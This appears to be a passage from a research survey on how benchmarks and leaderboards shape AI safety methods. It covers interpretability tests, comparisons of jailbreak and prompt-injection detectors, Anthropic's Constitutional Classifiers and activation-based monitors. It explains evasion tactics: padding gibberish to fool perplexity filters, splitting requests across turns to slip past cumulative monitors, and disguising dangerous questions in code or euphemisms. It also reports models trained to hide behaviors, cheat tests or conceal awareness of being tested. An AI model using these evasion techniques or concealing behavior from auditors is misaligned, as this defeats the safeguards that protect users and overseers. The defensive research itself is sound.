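MIB was the basis of a competition at a 2025 workshop, which gives some idea of who used it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams on the circuit track and two methods from one team on the other track. Arad and Belinkov organized the competition and were also members of one of the circuit teams.

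Three of the four teams improved on methods that MIB had supplied as baselines. One averaged the scores of several gradient methods, another chose connections more carefully from such scores, and the team on the causal variable track extended DAS. Only the fourth team used a different unit, scoring whole paths through the model. These entries resemble the small changes to a record holder that Koch and Peterson describe. But a competition with a deadline and ready-made code encourages small changes anyway, and four teams are too few to represent a field.

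The extensions of DAS also show how a score can rise without the explanation getting better. On Llama 3.1, they located a city's country 70 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that functions this flexible may find features the model doesn't contain, because the functions can themselves learn the variable. They call for further checks, which the leaderboard's metric doesn't include.

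### AxBench: letting prompting compete

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, defined their test by what people want to do with a model and not by the form of the explanation. One task is to detect whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The other is to make a model bring the concept into its answers. For an interpretability method, the interface is

detect(activations) → score

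control(activations) → changed activations

Wu and colleagues also included methods that don't use activations, such as fine-tuning and asking the model to mention the concept. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models and had another language model write the examples.

The harness's scorer is an LLM judge that rates each controlled answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it is relevant to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1 + 1), or 1.2, while an answer that is fluent and relevant but leaves out the concept gets 0.

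| Method | Detection (AUC) | Control (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (best version) | – | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activations on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. This simple calculation detected concepts as well as any other method. Counting words also beat SAEs at detection by more than 20 points. Prompting was clearly the best at control. Among the methods that change activations in a learned direction, ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, came closest to prompting.

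The word-count result may partly reflect the habits of the language model that wrote the test texts. SAEs were also at a disadvantage, because AxBench used automatically written labels to choose the dictionary entry for each concept, and Wu and colleagues say these labels often miss abstract ideas. When they used the training examples to choose the entry instead, the SAE's detection score rose to 0.917. Its control score stayed about the same, at 0.157, so bad labels don't explain its poor control score.

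*Steering LLMs?* (2026) challenges AxBench's verdict, claiming in its title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It uses data from Stack Exchange forums but still reports AxBench's ratings, so it accepts AxBench's way of scoring.

AxBench and SAEBench both appeared in early 2025, after more than a year of intense work on SAEs, so neither can have made SAEs popular. If anything, AxBench shows the value of a wide interface. SAEBench could rank SAEs in great detail without showing that a one-line prompt does some of the same tasks better. SAEs can still find concepts nobody thought to look for, an advantage that AxBench doesn't measure.

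### AuditBench: an investigator with tools

The task in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is to look for something unexpected, and its interface is the loosest of the four. Its 56 models are each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions each model and then writes ten guesses about the behavior. The harness's scorer is again an LLM judge, which decides whether any guess is right.

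The agent can use the method under test as a tool during its investigation. The tool can return text, scores or a list of features, provided the agent can read them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus one way of prompting the model unusually | 34.5–35.0% |
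| The same, with a helper model writing many prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat plus summaries from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat plus answers altered by an "honesty" direction | 22.3% |

Unusual ways of prompting, such as making the model continue a raw text or write the user's next message, helped only when a helper model thought up the prompts. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though they did help with individual behaviors. In one set of models, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE.

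Tools that produced good evidence on their own often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give several reasons for it. The agent ignored some tools, and never used raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted it. For example, the honesty direction made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. Sometimes the agent saw the evidence but missed its meaning. In a model that cheated on programming tests, an SAE found features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

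SAEBench and MIB score methods by themselves, so a high score might not mean that a method helps anyone find out what a model is doing. But the gap between score and usefulness also depends on the investigator. Haiku is Anthropic's small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

The comparison between kinds of tools was also uneven. The helper model could write new prompts and take hints from the agent, while the SAE tool read activations from 50 generic prompts. A behavior that appears only in special situations might never have shown up in them. Sheshadri and colleagues also had to filter the SAE's output in several stages before the agent could use it. So even an open interface requires an adapter, and its quality affects the score.

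### Explanations in prose

AuditBench can take a written explanation directly. One of its tools, the *activation oracle*, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It was one of the two most useful tools that read or changed activations, beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviors. The oracle led to the right answer in 14 of 16 runs on the hidden bias against AI regulation.

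SAEBench accepts prose more indirectly. A language model writes a description of a dictionary entry, and an LLM judge uses the description to predict which texts will activate that entry. The score is the accuracy of those predictions. This is a sensible way to score a description, but it doesn't test whether the description explains what the model does with the entry once it is active. MIB has no way to score prose, so a researcher who wrote a good account of how a model answers a question would first have to turn it into a circuit or a set of features.

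Some researchers learn to avoid the problem by choosing different questions. Northeastern's *Week 3*, a course page from David Bau's interpretability lab, advises students to convert free-form tasks into ones with a single-token answer where possible. For example, they should have a model fill in the gap in "This is a pun because the word ___ has two meanings" instead of asking it to explain why a sentence is a pun. With a one-token answer, the page explains, a researcher knows exactly where to look for the model's decision, which has no single location when it is spread over 100 tokens.

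The conversion also changes what students study. The sentence with the gap already includes the fact that the pun depends on a double meaning, so the model only has to find the word, which it could do without being able to explain the joke.

MIB also favors short answers. All the names in its sentence-completion task are single tokens, and Mueller and colleagues left Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic tests on the circuit track because those models split numbers into separate digits. Bau co-wrote MIB, but the course page bases its advice on what the analysis methods need and doesn't mention any leaderboard. Researchers had been using single-token tasks for years before MIB, and Mueller and colleagues chose two of its tasks because people had already studied them extensively. The analysis methods probably shaped both the advice and the benchmark.

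Researchers have also kept building methods that explain models in prose. Mueller and colleagues cite FIND, a 2023 benchmark that tests how well AI agents describe what a model's components do. Adam Karvonen, who co-led SAEBench, later led the work on activation oracles, even though SAEBench can't score them.

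## Controlled experiments: excluded and admitted methods under one test

The most direct way to find out what a harness loses by excluding a method is to test it and admitted methods on the same data. Such tests on image defenses mostly supported RobustBench's exclusions. Several teams have run similar comparisons for attacks on language models and included detectors that a harness might exclude because they need readable text, extra model calls or control over the prompt.

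These experiments measure methods, not researchers' choices, so even a strong result for an excluded method can't show that the harness caused its neglect.

### Fifteen defenses on the same prompts

Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, compared 15 system-level defenses. They trained several small classifiers on prompts from 18 datasets, then tested all the defenses on held-out prompts from those datasets and on prompts from nine others. The table gives results for the nine other datasets, which are the fairer test because the small classifiers had not trained on them. These datasets contain 376 malicious and 10,327 harmless prompts. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

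| Method under test | Type | Malicious prompts caught | False alarms | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Small classifier | 91% | 3% | 0.02 s |
| GPT-2 | Small classifier | 76% | 1% | 0.01 s |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | LLM judge trained for the task | 94% | 5% | 0.95 s |
| Llama Guard 2 | LLM judge trained for the task | 50% | 2% | 0.14 s |
| Vicuna-13B with a written policy | LLM judge, prompted only | 52% | 63% | 0.49 s |
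| SmoothLLM | Multi-step | 56% | 19% | 18 s |
| Perplexity filter | Single score | 0.3% | 15% | 0.08 s |

On these figures, a harness that excluded multi-step detectors and perplexity filters would have lost nothing. It might have lost a little by excluding LLM judges. Granite Guardian caught slightly more than DeBERTa but raised more false alarms, so it's unclear which would catch more at the same false-alarm rate. Time is a weak reason to exclude the judges, since most answered in under a second. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) likewise found that most safety filters add only a modest delay.

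The choice of attacks put SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter at a disadvantage. Both were designed against GCG, whose prompts contain gibberish. The nine other datasets include no GCG prompts, and only about 100 of the 1,844 malicious test prompts in the 18 original datasets came from GCG. A filter that caught all of these and nothing else would have caught less than 6 percent of the malicious prompts in those datasets. The perplexity filter caught 9 percent, with 10 percent false alarms.

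SmoothLLM's false alarms may also be partly due to the scoring. Zizzo and colleagues searched the model's answers for stock refusal phrases, and their list includes "I do not" and "Hello!", which can appear in a helpful answer.

Zizzo and colleagues conclude that either the public datasets represent real jailbreaks well enough, and a small classifier can compete with a large judge, or the large judges handle new attacks better but nobody has the data to show it.

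### Confidence in the first token

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, present a detector called FJD, which relies on the observation that models are often less sure how to begin their answer to a jailbreak. It has three steps:

1. Put a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", in front of the prompt.
2. Run the protected model and read its raw outputs z for the first token of the answer.
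3. Compute max softmax(z/τ), the probability of the likeliest token, and flag the prompt if it falls below a threshold.

The temperature τ matters because some models give their top first token a probability near 1 on every prompt. Suppose two prompts give raw outputs of (10, 9, 1) and (10, 8, 8). With τ = 1 the top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, so confidence looks higher on the second prompt. With τ = 2 they are 0.62 and 0.58, and the order reverses.

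Chen and colleagues compared FJD with a perplexity filter, SmoothLLM and GradSafe, which examines the model's gradients. They used six open models, harmful requests from a standard collection, and harmless prompts from three datasets. The table gives the AUC on Vicuna-7B. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Attack | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | GradSafe | FJD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (gibberish suffix) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
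| AutoDAN (readable text from an automated search) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Hand-written prompts that pit instructions against safety training | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Cipher (request in code, with examples) | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The four detectors rank in the opposite order on GCG from their order on each of the other attacks. A leaderboard that used only GCG would put the perplexity filter first and FJD last. The ranking also depends on the protected model, since on Llama 2 7B FJD won on GCG too, with 0.999 against 0.972.

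FJD looks less impressive at a fixed threshold. On Vicuna-7B it caught 84 percent of Cipher prompts with 20 percent false alarms, and 62 percent of GCG prompts with 28 percent false alarms. Few companies could accept blocking a fifth of ordinary requests. The perplexity filter caught 97 percent of GCG prompts with 4 percent false alarms. SmoothLLM's results are probably too favorable, because Chen and colleagues assumed that it never raises a false alarm.

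FJD's main advantage is that it adds little running time. Llama 2 took 394 seconds to process a set of harmless prompts with no detector, 396 with FJD, 405 with GradSafe, 412 with the perplexity filter and 1,568 with SmoothLLM. But when the attacker knew about FJD and optimized against it on Vicuna-7B, its AUC fell to 0.48, no better than guessing.

FJD also shows how much a missing input can matter. If a harness ran the protected model on the original prompt and gave detectors the first-token probabilities, FJD could run, but without its added instruction. Chen and colleagues tested this reduced version on Vicuna-7B, and its AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.17 for AutoDAN and from 0.73 to 0.03 for GCG. The leaderboard would list FJD as a terrible detector because the interface didn't let it add one short sentence.

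### Why perplexity catches gibberish but misses prose

GCG chooses tokens for their effect on the protected model and doesn't require them to make sense together. Each token is therefore improbable given the ones before it, which is what perplexity measures. *Breaking the Assumptions* cites an earlier finding that almost 90 percent of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000.

In a fluent jailbreak, such as a request to play a chemist with no safety rules, each word plausibly follows the ones before it. The harm is in the meaning, which perplexity doesn't measure. Cipher prompts are even more predictable than ordinary requests because they follow a fixed format and include worked examples. The filter therefore almost always ranked the harmless prompt as more suspicious, giving an AUC of 0.03. Flagging unusually predictable text instead would give an AUC of 0.97 on Cipher but would miss GCG.

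An attacker can also hide gibberish by padding it with predictable text, because perplexity depends on the average log-probability of all the tokens in the prompt. Suppose a hypothetical prompt has 20 ordinary tokens whose log-probabilities average −3 and 20 gibberish tokens that average −9. The overall average is −6 and the perplexity is about 403. Adding 300 very predictable tokens that average −0.5 raises the overall average to about −1.15 and lowers the perplexity to about 3, compared with about 20 for the ordinary tokens alone.

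Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, put a dull story about a trip to the grocery store in front of the prompt five times. On one model, a perplexity filter that had stopped every GCG attack then stopped none. A filter that checks short windows of text should still detect GCG's gibberish, but it can't detect an attack whose prompt is fluent throughout.

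### Hidden states, altered copies and judges

Azov and colleagues tested SALLIE, their activation-based detector, alongside a perplexity filter, JailGuard and two LLM judges. SALLIE stores the activations of about 65,000 labeled training examples. For a new prompt, it finds the most similar stored examples at each layer and scores the layer by the share that are malicious. If four of the five nearest are malicious, the layer scores 0.8. SALLIE then averages the layer scores and compares the result with a threshold.

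The test included jailbreaks and *prompt injections*, texts meant to make an AI system ignore the instructions of the application it runs in. The text portion had 913 attacks and 600 harmless prompts.

| Method under test | Jailbreaks caught | Injections caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 1% | 33% | 33% |
| JailGuard (eight altered copies) | 88% | 20% | 8% |
| SALLIE, reading Phi-3.5 | 61% | 68% | 0.5% |
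| SALLIE, reading Gemma-3 | 80% | 75% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 96% | 92% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini as judge | 93% | 99% | 0% |

JailGuard beat both versions of SALLIE on jailbreaks but did much worse on injections. A plausible reason is that an injection in plain prose still works after small changes, so the eight answers are similar and JailGuard doesn't flag it.

The judges were the best text detectors, and a harness that supplied only activations would have excluded them. On images, however, GPT-4.1 Mini missed 33 percent of the jailbreaks and 23 percent of the injections, while SALLIE reading Phi-3.5 missed none of the 646 attacks, with a false alarm rate of 11 percent. A more general configuration of SALLIE, with only its threshold adjusted, missed 2.5 percent and raised no false alarms. A harness that excluded either family would therefore lose useful detectors.

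The false-alarm rates vary even though Azov and colleagues tried to control them. They set the thresholds for SALLIE and the perplexity filter to allow at most 0.1 percent false alarms on a separate validation set. But nearly all the harmless validation texts were exam questions, while the harmless test prompts were yes/no questions, general instructions and hotel reviews. On the test prompts, the perplexity filter's false-alarm rate rose to 33 percent. JailGuard kept its original threshold, so its results might improve with tuning.

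SALLIE took between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds on a text of 1,000 tokens, and JailGuard took about 13 seconds per input. They ran on different systems, so the times are only roughly comparable.

### Attacks that adapt to the defense

Most of these comparisons used standard attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked seven defenses on Vicuna-7B with a search that combines fluent sentences. The search took the defense into account in all but one case. They set every detector with an adjustable threshold to block 1 percent of 805 ordinary instructions.

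Without a defense, the attack succeeded on 74 percent of harmful requests. An 8-billion-parameter LLM judge cut this to 3 percent. A method like SmoothLLM cut it to 65 percent, and the other five defenses made no clear difference. One of the five was a linear probe on a middle layer, the kind of detector the invented harness accepts most easily. It separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93 but blocked none of the attack prompts.

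This is the clearest case in which excluding a method would do harm. A harness that gave detectors only activations, and tested them only on ordinary harmful prompts, would rank the probe highly and leave out the judge, the one defense that worked. However, the judge gives only a yes or no, so Alotaibi and Ahmed couldn't set it to the same 1 percent false-alarm rate. And when a language model rewrote the attack prompts instead, 19 percent got past the judge.

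Monitors that follow a whole conversation, which HarmBench and JailbreakBench can't test properly, have less in their favor. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested one that keeps a running total of suspicion:

G_i = max(0, G_(i−1) + ℓ_i)

Here ℓ_i is positive if turn i looks harmful and negative if it looks harmless, and the monitor stops the conversation once G reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and an attacker splits a request into four turns that score −0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.3. The total never rises above 0.1. In the experiment, the monitor missed 87.9 percent of the successful jailbreaks. This supports the view that such monitors are neglected because they work poorly, though only for designs that score each turn separately. A judge that reads the whole conversation might detect the overall request.

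### A filter that copies the scorer

An LLM judge can score well just because it resembles the harness's scorer, as Llama Guard would have on the first version of JailbreakBench. Kim and colleagues separate a defense's definition of harm from its means of enforcing that definition. To study enforcement alone, they defined an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "purple". They trained three models to avoid the word, and the models nearly always did so on ordinary questions, but at most 3.5 percent of the time with GCG suffixes. A few lines of code that block any answer containing "purple" would enforce the definition perfectly.

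Kim and colleagues then applied the same trick to a real benchmark, DecodingTrust. It counts an answer as toxic if Perspective API, an online service that rates text, scores it above 0.5. They used Perspective API as an output filter with the same cutoff, and measured toxicity fell to zero, from 41 percent for GPT-4 and 80 percent for Llama 2.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. A model gives harmful answers to 60 of 100 jailbreaks, and the harness's scorer flags 45 of those answers as harmful. Filter A is a copy of the scorer. Filter B is a different model that blocks 42 of the 45 answers the scorer flags and 13 of the 15 it misses.

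| Defense | Harmful answers that get through | Attack success the harness reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 45% |
| Filter A, a copy of the scorer | 15 | 0% |
| Filter B, a different model | 5 | 3% |

The harness ranks A first, although A lets through three times as many harmful answers as B. A more accurate scorer would reduce the error, but a copy of that scorer would still get a perfect score.

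Checking whether a filter harms ordinary use doesn't reliably expose the problem. Filtering with Perspective API didn't change the models' scores on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. HarmBench's own classifier, used as a filter, would get a perfect score on HarmBench, but it blocked 64.3 percent of Llama 2's answers on SQuAD and cut the model's score from 51.7 to 16.8 percent.

Circular scoring justifies keeping a judge off a leaderboard that uses a similar judge as its scorer, or ranking it separately, but it doesn't justify excluding LLM judges everywhere. Zizzo and colleagues and Azov and colleagues took their labels from the source datasets, so a judge gained nothing by agreeing with a scorer. A linear probe trained on a scorer's verdicts would also learn some of the scorer's mistakes, so the problem isn't limited to judges. Kim and colleagues themselves want researchers to include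 output filters as a baseline, because a filter built from the benchmark's definition shows how easily a method can get a perfect score.

### Changing only the pipeline

A method can also pass through the interface and still get a meaningless score. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, measured this for 10 language models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They kept the models and questions the same but changed how the software prompted the models, limited their output, extracted their answers and computed the scores.

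Some of the largest score changes came from fixing simple mismatches. One benchmark stopped reading at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes a line break in its reasoning before it answers, so the benchmark recorded nothing. Letting the model finish raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Another benchmark allowed five tokens per answer, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16. The benchmark scored the error messages as answers, and the model got 0.3 percent. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model got 81.4 percent.

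Other differences came from choices that reasonable people could make either way. On one benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 45.7 percent when it wrote its answers and 86.6 percent when the software compared the probabilities of the options. Qwen3.6 scored 85.9 and 59.2 percent, respectively, so the scoring method determined which model scored higher.

When Berriche and colleagues ran all ten models through one standardized harness, nine moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. These are the worst cases, though, and the median change among the eight models affected by the choice between written answers and probabilities was only 2.8 points. The harness also involves debatable choices, such as using an LLM judge to extract and score answers.

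The audit compares models, not safety methods, but the same mismatches could affect a detector. An LLM judge that reasons before giving its verdict would fail under a five-token limit, just as GPT-5.4 did. The resulting very low leaderboard score could discourage researchers more than leaving the judge out of the harness would.

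## What researchers say, and what was built without a leaderboard

To find out why researchers neglected a method, we have to do more than test it. We can ask researchers how they choose their work. We can also look at AI companies, which need defenses that work on their own products and have less reason to care about an academic ranking.

### Eight interviews

For *The Trust Paradox*, Pouya Sadeghi of the University of Waterloo interviewed eight computer scientists about how they use language-model leaderboards. They were five PhD students, one master's student and two postdocs. Three worked on natural language processing (NLP), two on human–computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area.

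All three NLP researchers said that reviewers expect a comparison with the state of the art, the pressure Koch and Peterson describe. One called it "a tradition". Another admitted to being "heavily biased with the literature because I need to compare", so the published baselines determined what the next paper had to include. Researchers in human–computer interaction, by contrast, can publish papers that use older models, and the systems and privacy researchers said people in their fields care more about formal guarantees than benchmark scores.

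The interviews contain less about how people choose a problem. One NLP researcher looked for gaps that the leaderboards left, because "novel research comes from small areas they're not doing well". The leaderboards influenced this researcher's choice by making the crowded benchmarks less appealing.

In *The Trust Paradox*, seven of the eight participants relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues when they needed a model for a project. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. One participant said "I've never checked it", and only three of the eight used a leaderboard to narrow their options. These findings are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that all eight distrusted the rankings but used them anyway as a rough guide.

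Eight people, recruited through one university and their acquaintances, can't represent a field, and they may not act on the motives they describe. Another limitation is that the leaderboards they discussed rank models rather than defenses. An NLP researcher who has to compare against the best model can usually run it, but a researcher whose defense doesn't fit a harness may have no way to enter.

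Safety researchers have sometimes commented on their own tests. Croce and co-authors wrote that RobustBench's restrictions might hold back robust models, and SAEBench's developers blamed narrow evaluations for their field's reliance on one metric. Both comments come from papers that proposed better ways to test, so the writers had some reason to stress the old ones' faults.

### The case for testing whole systems

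Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, make a broader complaint in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*. They think the many conference papers on *red teaming* language models, which means attacking them on purpose to find their weaknesses, address the wrong problems. They distinguish a model from a product built on it, and both from the system, which also includes the monitoring, staff and users around the product. They think researchers test the model too much and the system too little.

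Their main argument is that a company can do things a model can't, such as follow a conversation over many turns, ban a user, or patch a weakness after somebody exploits it. Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 1 in 50 chance of working. A test that allows 200 attempts has a 98 percent chance of recording a success. If the company bans the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to 18 percent, although the attacker may open another account.

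They also argue that researchers spend too much effort on attacks that fit in a single message. Input and output filters make these attacks easier to stop, while models trained to resist them remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages.

Wang and colleagues ran no experiments, but they cite a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, which found that most cover only the model and not how people will use it. The survey supports their description of the field, but it counted tests rather than defenses, so it doesn't show whether the tests changed what anyone built. The difficulty of building realistic tests may explain much of the pattern. Wang and colleagues point out that realistic tests of AI agents need simulated websites, virtual machines and network traffic, which take a great deal of engineering.

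The best defense of model-level tests is that they are repeatable and isolate causes. Anyone can download an open model, run the same prompts and get the same answers. Tests of a deployed system can be hard to repeat because the company can change its filters overnight, as OpenAI probably did to stop the GCG attack. If a whole system resists an attack, the result alone doesn't show which part stopped it. Wang and colleagues accept this point and recommend also testing each safeguard separately, since a strong one can hide a weak one.

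Testing a model and a filter separately isn't enough to tell how well they work together, either. Suppose the model refuses 90 of 100 attacks and the filter catches 90 of the same 100. Together they might stop anywhere from 90 to 100, depending on how many attacks they both miss.

Repeatability is also a reason to test software that everyone can run. Testing an open model with an open filter in front of it is as repeatable as testing the model alone, and JailbreakBench includes such filters. Repeatability therefore justifies leaving out account bans, human reviewers and filters that only a company can run, but not HarmBench's narrower focus on the model.

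### Constitutional Classifiers

HarmBench's developers described filtering as the most widely used defense in production. Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers, a well-documented example of such a filter, without a public leaderboard.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) introduced the first version. Its "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial training examples, then trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers as the model writes them.

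According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent but raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to break a system, found one *universal jailbreak*, a strategy that works across most questions in a subject. A later bounty, announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, tested an updated version before its public release.

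Further attacks exposed a weakness in the design. Each classifier saw only the prompt or only the answer, so an attacker could disguise either one. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a dangerous question through a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it, which made the prompt look harmless. An attacker could also make the answer look harmless by having the model call chemical ingredients "food flavorings".

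Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the replacement, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 as follows:

1. A linear probe reads the model's activations at every layer while it writes, and averages its scores over recent tokens.
2. If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the whole exchange to a separate classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. About 5.5 percent of traffic gets this far.
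3. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high.

The combined score is

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

where positive values mean "probably harmful". If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, z is 0.65, so the probe's suspicion outweighs the classifier's doubt.

The probe takes very little compute. In one worked example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

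From the outside, this system takes a prompt and returns text, so it could serve as HarmBench's target f. The hypothetical detector harness would have handled it badly, because it supplied only one layer of activations and allowed no second model. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did worse with fewer layers, and combining it with the classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for the combination using the same exchanges they tested it on, which slightly inflates its measured performance, but equal weights did nearly as well.

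### Measuring a defense by the effort to break it

Anthropic asked its attackers to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An LLM judge wrote a marking scheme for each question and scored the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the marks of an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that got harmful answers to more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

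| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Answered all eight | Relative computing cost | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

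High-risk attacks per thousand attempts fell from 0.019 for the oldest version (top row) to 0.005 for the newest (bottom row), which Cunningham and colleagues call the most robust. That claim is less certain than it sounds, because the 0.005 figure is based on a single attack. If the newest version were as weak as the oldest, we would expect 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 percent chance of seeing one or none. If it were only as strong as the version in the third row, that chance would be 48 percent. The evidence for the drop in cost is much stronger.

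The conditions also changed between rows. The classifiers protected three different Claude models, and Anthropic revised the questions and the bounty payments. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of protected model matters little. That may be true, but a shared harness would have kept the model, questions and payments fixed.

Anthropic's announcement reports that the refusal rate fell 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. The drop is only about a third when measured against the top row of the table, which uses the same two-classifier design. The two middle versions refused fewer requests than the newest one.

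The zeros in the fourth column may also reflect who was attacking. Experts outside the bounty program later used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row.

Cunningham and colleagues presented this work at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning venue, even though it had no leaderboard. But they could offer reviewers an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the newest version alone, about 43 weeks of full-time work for one person. Most university groups couldn't pay for a custom evaluation on that scale, so they have more reason to choose a method that an existing harness can test.

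Automation may change this. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an in-house method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed in October, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues had thought adaptive attacks could not be automated. If someone released an automated attacker this strong and it worked on other defenses, a leaderboard could accept designs that RobustBench has to exclude.

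### Monitors that don't block

A filter has to decide before the user sees the answer. Companies also run monitors that flag conversations for later review, and these monitors can use much more context.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Claude judges its own conversations. After each answer, the software adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude reports whether the user wanted something harmful, what kind of harm it was, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words.

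On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger Anthropic classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with 1 percent false alarms. That false-alarm rate would be too high for a filter. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful. Self-assessment would flag 78 of them, along with 999 harmless ones. Reviewers can sort the flagged conversations by priority, but users would not tolerate 999 mistaken refusals.

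HarmBench and JailbreakBench can't properly test a monitor that follows whole conversations. The 78 percent figure doesn't fill that gap, because it measures agreement with another Anthropic classifier, and both may miss the same misuse. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that their other methods had missed. This is better evidence that the method works, though only Anthropic has the conversations needed to check it.

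OpenAI uses a similar sequence to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer, then a model that reviews what the agents did, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people. The company tests these monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current traffic.

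### Monitors built on interpretability tools

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the team has moved toward work that can improve safety now or within 18 months. The reasons come from running the models and include no benchmark scores. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. AI systems have also misbehaved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on real targets, and someone has to work out why.

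Lindsey writes that the concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic describes as building on its interpretability research, already inspects activations but outputs only a number.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that puts activations into words. It uses two copies of the model under study, one that learns to turn an activation into a written description and one that learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain the information needed to rebuild it.

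The description doesn't have to be readable or true, because training rewards only the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and it beat the baselines. In their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

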